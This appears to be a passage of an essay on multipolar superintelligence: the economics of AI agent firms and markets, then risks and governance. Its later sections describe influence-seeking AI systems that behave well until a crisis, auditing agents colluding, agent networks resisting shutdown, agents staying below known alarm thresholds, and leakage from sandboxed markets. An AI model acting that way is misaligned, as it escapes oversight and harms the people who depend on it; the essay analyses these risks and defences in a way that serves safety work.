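- All the firms sell the same product, and demand for it is very large.
- Competition is intense enough that even a giant firm only breaks even, because a rival could otherwise replace it.

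The result applies to a market that grows without limit, and the change could be much smoother in a real one, because the formula gives only small differences near the threshold. If y is 1.01, a firm with a million agents produces only about 7% more per agent than a firm with a thousand. On the other side of the threshold, at 0.99, a firm of 34 agents loses only about 2% compared with a firm of the ideal size, 174. Many companies survive with much larger disadvantages. Imas and colleagues also say that their scenarios aren't forecasts, and that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

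The fixed rental price matters most for ownership. If one firm employed nearly all the agents in an industry, the developer of their model could raise its price or enter the industry itself. The theory covers who employs the agents but not who owns the model they run on. Only a few companies train such models today.

### Why this is a problem for the diffuse view

A group of agents can outperform a large human organisation only if its members work together very well. In this theory, the same ability removes the limit on the size of a firm, so the better the agents coordinate, the more reason one company has to employ all of them. A superintelligence could still emerge from competition without anyone planning it, but it might have a single owner by then.

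*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives further reasons to expect large firms. People can pass on only some of what they know, and most would rather not work, so firms spend a lot on communication and supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. A firm can also use data from its agents' work to improve them, then copy the improvement to every agent it runs.

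The threshold result covers one product, so it doesn't show that one firm would dominate every industry. Hadfield and Koh describe another model in which that becomes more likely. As it gets cheaper for a firm to maintain many skills, and as industries come to need similar ones, an economy of specialised firms suddenly turns into one with a few large firms that operate almost everywhere. Koh co-wrote both papers and this other model, so they don't independently support each other.

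Hayek's argument about local knowledge was a reason to expect the agents to trade in markets rather than work inside one firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens that argument by turning what local managers know into data that a headquarters can use. AI also lets the headquarters process far more of that data.

They use a model in which a headquarters and N local managers each decide how much effort to invest. If the headquarters owns everything, it can coordinate the sites, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. If managers own their sites, they work harder because they could keep a share α of that value without the headquarters. When the headquarters can keep track of only K sites, central ownership is certain to be better if

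λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If the headquarters of a 100-café chain with an α of 0.2 can follow 50 of the cafés, central ownership is certain to win only once coordination multiplies the value of effort by 2.4. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 is enough. The formula gives a sufficient condition, so central ownership may also win at lower multipliers.

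Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why decisions might stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly, and privacy laws can stop a company from pooling data. A distant headquarters may be too slow for decisions that must be made in milliseconds. They expect such cases to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves.

### Would the agents need to trade at all?

The forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and questions whether advanced AIs would have any use for markets. According to the post, AIs could copy skills to each other by sharing parameters, so they would no more need prices and contracts than the two halves of a brain do.

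Some commenters gave good replies. One doubted that a single AI could hold the details of every job at once. Others raised concerns about confidential information and the risk of fraud, since a company that installs parameters from a stranger's AI has to trust that they work as promised.

The post is more convincing about copies of one model with one owner than about agents from competing companies. Two banks may be technically able to merge their agents' knowledge, but neither wants the other to have its customer records, so somebody would have to buy one of the banks first.

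A single owner may also want its agents to trade. Coase observed that a department store can assign floor space by order or let its departments bid for it. Similarly, one research team ran all of Qi and colleagues' artificial economy, which the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes. If trade makes a group of agents more capable, a company can set up a market inside its own data centre, so the agents don't need different owners to get that benefit.

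### Agents also make markets cheaper

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, make the case for markets. Much of the cost of using a market is human labour: learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. AI agents may soon do all of this very cheaply. An agent can ask a hundred suppliers for quotes at once and bargain with each for weeks. If buying becomes easy enough, a firm has less reason to do a job itself.

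Their paper is mainly about consumers and digital markets, and they explicitly set superintelligence aside. They also expect new problems. If every job seeker has an agent that sends thousands of tailored applications, employers will struggle to find the right person. Sellers may respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to make search easier and so lead sellers to charge the same price for the same product, but prices largely failed to converge.

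Even a busy market might depend on a few companies. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from agents that a platform lends them. A platform can give its own agents better data and restrict agents from outside. One company would then supply both the market and the agents negotiating in it.

Checking work may not get much cheaper either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of doing measurable work is falling towards zero, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Using one AI to check another helps less than it seems to, because both may miss the same errors.

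This affects both firms and markets, but I think it hurts markets more. A company can read its own agents' logs, retest the agents and shut them down, while a customer who buys an answer from someone else's agent usually can't. However, Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees on AI work, which would help strangers trade. They also think one person with AI could do the work of a traditional start-up, which might mean many more small firms.

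Markets need legal institutions too. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company has to register before it can sue or be sued, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no similar registration system. Governments could make a registered person or company responsible for everything an agent does, but courts rarely hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. Governments could instead let agents own assets and be sued themselves. Until lawmakers settle who is liable, trading with an unfamiliar agent will be risky, whereas a company can use its own agents without writing contracts between them.

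Agents reduce both of the costs Coase described, that of trading in markets and that of organizing work inside a firm, but nobody has measured which is falling faster. Copies of one model can already share all their work inside a company, while trade between strangers still needs new laws and ways to check quality. This gives large firms an advantage at first, though better institutions could reduce it.

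### When a mixed team beats a better AI

*Organizing Intelligence* also gives a reason why combining different workers can beat using many copies of the best one. Suppose producing software takes both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. If a team's average scores are a and b, its competence is

2/(1/a + 1/b),

which penalises a team heavily for being bad at either skill. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 at both is more than twice as competent as any of these people, but a firm of its copies loses to the mixed team if the two firms coordinate equally well and cost the same.

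Some workers are valuable only in a team. The example includes a coordinator who scores 1 at both skills but has a y of 0.97. She would produce about 2.4 units alone, but adding her to a team of six specialists raises the team's output from about 83 units to 91.

In this example, people keep their advantage only until the AI scores above 5 at both skills, unless they are cheaper or coordinate better. The theory also covers only one type of AI at a time. If several developers' models had different strengths, combining them would be better by the same arithmetic, which is consistent with the experiments that mixed models from three developers. A single firm could still run the combined team.

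### What companies and agents have done so far

Earlier computer systems often moved decisions to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. Computers were only one cause, since large chains also had more bargaining power with suppliers.

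Early data from the current AI boom shows smaller firms instead. According to studies that Imas and colleagues cite, start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups and have fewer layers of management. Software developers with AI tools work in smaller groups, and in one experiment a person with AI produced work as good as that of a two-person team without it.

This fits the theory, in which more competent AI can shrink firms before better coordination makes them grow. But it is weak evidence on whether work is moving from firms to markets, because the data covers only people. A company with 30 employees and 3,000 agents appears in employment statistics as a 30-person firm. Imas and colleagues want surveys to record the computing power that firms rent for agents as well as the number of people they employ.

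Freelance websites are more informative, because they are markets for small pieces of work. After chatbots arrived, there were fewer jobs, freelancers earned less, and the remaining jobs were more complex. Imas and colleagues see this as AI replacing people who work alone. These changes also suggest that some customers stopped buying simple work and did it themselves with AI, which is a move away from the market in Coase's sense.

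Very little data exists on how much agents buy from each other, so most evidence comes from experiments. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which language models differed widely in their ability to get good deals, much as in Anthropic's Project Deal. Other language models learned to cooperate in a repeated game where each player could gain by betraying the other, but failed in one where the players had to agree on whose preferred option to choose.

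Separate ownership doesn't guarantee competition either, because agents owned by different companies can still set prices partly as one firm would. In simulated markets, independent pricing algorithms have kept prices above the competitive level, and there is evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

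## Whether a superintelligence without a single maker would be more or less dangerous

The usual fears about a single project involve someone or something taking control on purpose. The project's owner might use a decisive strategic advantage to rule everyone else, or the AI might escape its owner when no rival is strong enough to stop it. With many owners, one person is less likely to end up ruling everyone. But several researchers argue that people could still lose control of their future, even if no AI ever schemed against them. When pricing algorithms keep petrol expensive without any agreement between their owners, they cause a small harm that nobody planned.

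### Getting what you measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) pointed out in *What failure looks like* that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can easily measure reported crime, for example, but it can lower that number either by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. AI lets organisations such as the police try far more strategies, so they will get much better at lowering reported crime, whether or not actual crime falls. Similarly, companies that use AI to raise profits may eventually raise them mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

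People would notice some of this and choose better measures. As the world became more complicated, though, they would need AI to find and fix the problems, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Meanwhile, most people would be getting richer, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a clear moment when everyone could see that things had gone badly wrong.

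The second half of Christiano's essay involves AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They might behave well until a war or cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail together, and then stop cooperating. Christiano wrote that this could happen in one computer or in an economy of interacting agents, but that an economy would give influence-seekers more openings. He also expected much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory if progress were fast enough. His warning is therefore about powerful AI in general, and only partly about AI with many makers.

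### The production web, step by step

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story driven mostly by competition. The story begins when several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job.

| What companies do | Why it makes sense for each company | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Let the software direct their staff | Rivals that do so make faster and more profitable decisions | Managers no longer make everyday decisions |
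| Trade mainly with other automated companies | Automated partners close deals more quickly | Companies run by people matter less |
| Replace their remaining workers with software and robots, and pay them generously to leave | Machines are quicker and cheaper | Workers can no longer strike or refuse an order |
| Stop using ordinary banks | Waiting for people to process payments wastes time | Regulators lose the payment records they relied on |

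By the end, the companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so they are hard to beat in court under competition law that looks mainly at consumer benefit. When people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

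Critch then changed the details, but the ending stayed the same. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so strict countries relax their rules or fall behind. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others carry on and the distracted person catches up. Fixing or closing one company would do little, because another would take its place.

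An obvious objection to the story is that shareholders need oxygen too, so an AI that did what its company's owners wanted would warn them and spend money on keeping them alive. The best reply is that the owners might tell the AI to consult them less often because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board might wish that all boards would keep the meetings, but the only board to keep them would lose business. This is the same trap as in the race model, with human review in place of safety precautions.

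The strength of the trap depends on how much review slows a company's growth. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size. Those that review major decisions grow by 10% a year, and the others by 15%. After 50 years, the careful companies produce only about 10% of the combined output. If review slows their growth by half a percentage point instead of five, they still produce about 45%. Nobody knows which figure is closer for highly automated companies, and the gap in growth could widen as AI gets faster and human reviewers don't. But laws requiring every company to review major decisions would remove the disadvantage, at least within the countries that enforced them.

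### Why governments might not step in

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might not pass or enforce such laws. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting and shopping, but also because these institutions need them to function. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

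States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what could follow. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and many give citizens less say in return. The comparison is not conclusive, however. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that exist beforehand may survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government can move the problem elsewhere when it tries to repair an unhealthy economy. If it taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising against any limits. This can all happen without a plot by AI systems, because each step benefits somebody.

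In the milder outcome, people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. To detect either outcome early, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

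*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume technology will keep advancing while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could instead cause unrest that slows AI development well before people become powerless, though Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make unrest easier for governments to predict and suppress.

The argument also holds if every company rents its agents from the same AI developer, because the pressure comes from competition between those companies. A single project without rivals would lose little by keeping human review, but everyone else would have to rely on its owner's goodwill.

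### The case for many systems

Evans and colleagues see having many AIs as a protection, and compare it to the separation of powers in the American constitution. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the risk assessments made by an executive-branch AI. They think this would work better than asking each developer to correct its own models, because human societies rely on roles and rules as well as personal virtue. A courtroom works largely because everyone knows what a judge and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles.

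Regulators may also find a network easier to inspect than a single mind. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it is hard to see why a large model does something, but that market rules can make agents' messages and payments visible, and slow or tax them. This is an advantage if somebody has built the market that way. In a network that grew without being designed, many messages would be private, and every agent would still contain a model that nobody fully understands.

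Slow change would also help, because people could learn from small failures. In a discussion below Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a half-broken world would last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose almost everything. He could also imagine a mixed outcome in which AI took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own systems. Christiano agreed that the period in which people could still change course might look brief to an onlooker. So having many developers doesn't guarantee a slow transition.

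### Shared faults, collusion and the missing off switch

Systems can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. If three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand will get past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, one in ten may get past them. The Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* adds that such a failure is hard to spot, because a human supervisor sees several confident agents agreeing, just as they would if they were right. Debating agents in experiments already tend to converge, and most agents today run on a few companies' models, so this is a serious weakness in the argument that many systems would be safer than one.

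Collusion would weaken the checks further. An auditing agent that gained from a company's success might overlook the company's faults, even without an explicit agreement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching payment records for money that moves in circles and for supposedly independent agents that set prices together. They also suggest requiring agents to deposit money before taking on risky work, which they would lose if they misbehaved.

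Stopping a network of AI agents is harder than stopping a single model, because an agent may have delegated parts of its job to other agents, which delegated them again. Switching off the first one leaves the rest running. People may also depend on the network too much to stop it. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. They would have nobody else to do the work, and the system would be powerful enough to resist being stopped.

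Today's networks of AI agents have something like an off switch, because a government can withdraw the few models that most agents run on, as the United States did with Anthropic's best ones in June 2026. Using more varied models would make shared faults less likely, but it would also make the network harder to stop, especially if some were open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

A superintelligence with many makers therefore seems less likely to give one person total power than one built by a single project, but harder to correct once something goes wrong. The most worrying case is one where thousands of owners use agents that run on the same few models and share their faults, and society depends on those agents too heavily for any government to withdraw the models.

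### How would anyone notice?

Unlike a single model, a network of AI agents has no release date, so there is no obvious time to test it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that become more capable by collaborating. In this model, runaway growth without collaboration requires one agent to pass a certain level of ability, but collaboration also lets growth take off once there are enough agents. Tests of individual agents could therefore miss the danger.

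The theory doesn't show whether current populations are near such a threshold, and there is little data to check it against. OpenAI's published results for teams on cybersecurity tasks, for example, only go up to 16 agents, while about 10,000 worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs that a patchwork AGI may be forming:

- Groups of agents routinely complete tasks that none of their members can do alone, across a wide range of subjects.
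- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability more and more often.
- Some agents settle into a stable group that exchanges a lot of information, which could become an "intelligence core".
- Problem-solving ability jumps suddenly while agents gather resources and coordinate more closely.

They accept that the change might be gradual, in which case overseers should watch both the level of these measures and how fast they are rising. They also want the exact alarm triggers kept secret, since agents might learn to stay just below a known limit.

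These are sensible things to measure, but only someone who can see most of the network could measure them. Agents copy themselves, create helpers and disappear, so even counting them may be hard. The measurements would also produce many false alarms. For example, a company's bookkeeping agents and its bank's payment agents might form a very stable group without being dangerous.

### Four layers of defence

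Tomašev and colleagues propose putting agents in a market designed for safety, with four layers of protection. A company could offer a bookkeeping agent there, for example.

The design of the market is the outermost technical layer. The agent gets an unforgeable identity tied to its legal owner. It registers as a bookkeeper, so it can open accounts but can't run unrelated code. The market keeps a permanent record of what it does. If it floods a shared database with information that is 95% redundant, it pays a high fee for making the database worse for others. When activity surges suddenly, automatic circuit breakers first raise charges or limit requests and, in an emergency, pause everything that isn't essential.

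The agent must also meet baseline safety requirements before it can enter the market. It has to resist malicious instructions from other agents, operate in its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person tells it to. The market has to track any work the agent delegates so that an overseer can stop that work too.

Monitoring continues after agents enter. Software scans for signs of a patchwork AGI, trained people investigate, and testers attack whole groups of agents to find weaknesses before anyone else does.

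These measures get their authority from regulation. Courts could hold a group of agents responsible much as they hold a company responsible for its employees' work. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, and governments could limit how much computing power one group accumulates.

The layers together provide strong protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons. The proposal uses AI to help monitor agents and to judge whether they have fulfilled complicated contracts. If the judges, monitors and bookkeepers all ran on the same model, one trick might get past several layers at once. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology doesn't exist yet, so the proposal is more a research plan than a system a government could adopt now.

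### What insulation costs, and who could impose it

The market is supposed to be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with people approving important actions before they affect anything outside. But agents are valuable because they affect things outside the market. A purchasing agent, for example, needs to be able to pay suppliers. Every channel that makes the market more useful also gives a dangerous system a way out, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem.

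Requiring human approval would also be expensive. If agents proposed a million important actions a day and each took a person five minutes to check, the work would require more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Most of them would probably start approving actions without reading them, and a very capable system could try to overwhelm or manipulate them.

Safer agents would cost more to run and respond more slowly, so buyers might choose less careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful sellers charge more. A bank that fears lawsuits might pay extra, but buyers have little reason to when the harm falls on strangers.

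No single company can solve this for a network that includes agents other than its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies deployments by how much governance their agents share, and identifies gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. A government could require agents to use approved markets, but agents already work on the open internet, and their owners could move to countries with weaker rules.

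The few companies that train frontier models and own most of the computing power have the most practical power. They could help protect the market from a superintelligence with no owner by, for example, refusing to serve agents without a registered identity. But this would give them even more control over everyone else, and could create the kind of central power that a market was supposed to avoid. Whoever ran the enforcement system could also abuse it, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might capture it.

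### What laws on large developers would miss

Current American state laws regulate whoever trains the models. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties, such as publishing how they manage catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds as the Californian law. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

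Both thresholds are a poor fit for a network. Only the operations used to train a model count, not those used to run it, so a company could earn billions of dollars and operate a million agents on rented models without becoming a frontier developer. The people who trained Covenant-72B over the internet wouldn't qualify either, since that run used only about a two-hundredth of the required computing power. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which might cover partners who train a model together, but probably not strangers trading in a market.

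The definition of catastrophic risk leaves an even larger gap. In both states it means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The frontier model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Most steps in Critch's story are ordinary business decisions, and gradual disempowerment may never produce such an incident. New York also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a stock market crash caused by trading agents wouldn't count by itself.

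The laws would still cover some important cases. Large developers have to assess the risks of using their models internally and normally send the state a summary every three months. This requirement applies to a company that runs ten thousand copies of its own model in its own data centre. A sudden disaster in an open network could also be covered if a frontier model materially contributed to it. The developer would then have to report it within 15 days of discovering it under California's law, or within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened under New York's. But the developer might not know what its customers' agents had done together.

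California's legislature recognised that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and require new laws. From 2027, a state department must review the existing law's definitions every year, but only those of frontier models and their developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses other kinds of threshold, including results on tests of dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could apply such a test to a group of agents and make whoever runs the orchestrator responsible for the group. If there is no orchestrator, they would have to place duties on the agents' owners or the companies that supply the models.

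New York could begin by asking developers to publish tests of large groups of their agents alongside tests of single models. This would not require a new law, because the office that administers the RAISE Act can consider further reporting requirements for safety and transparency.
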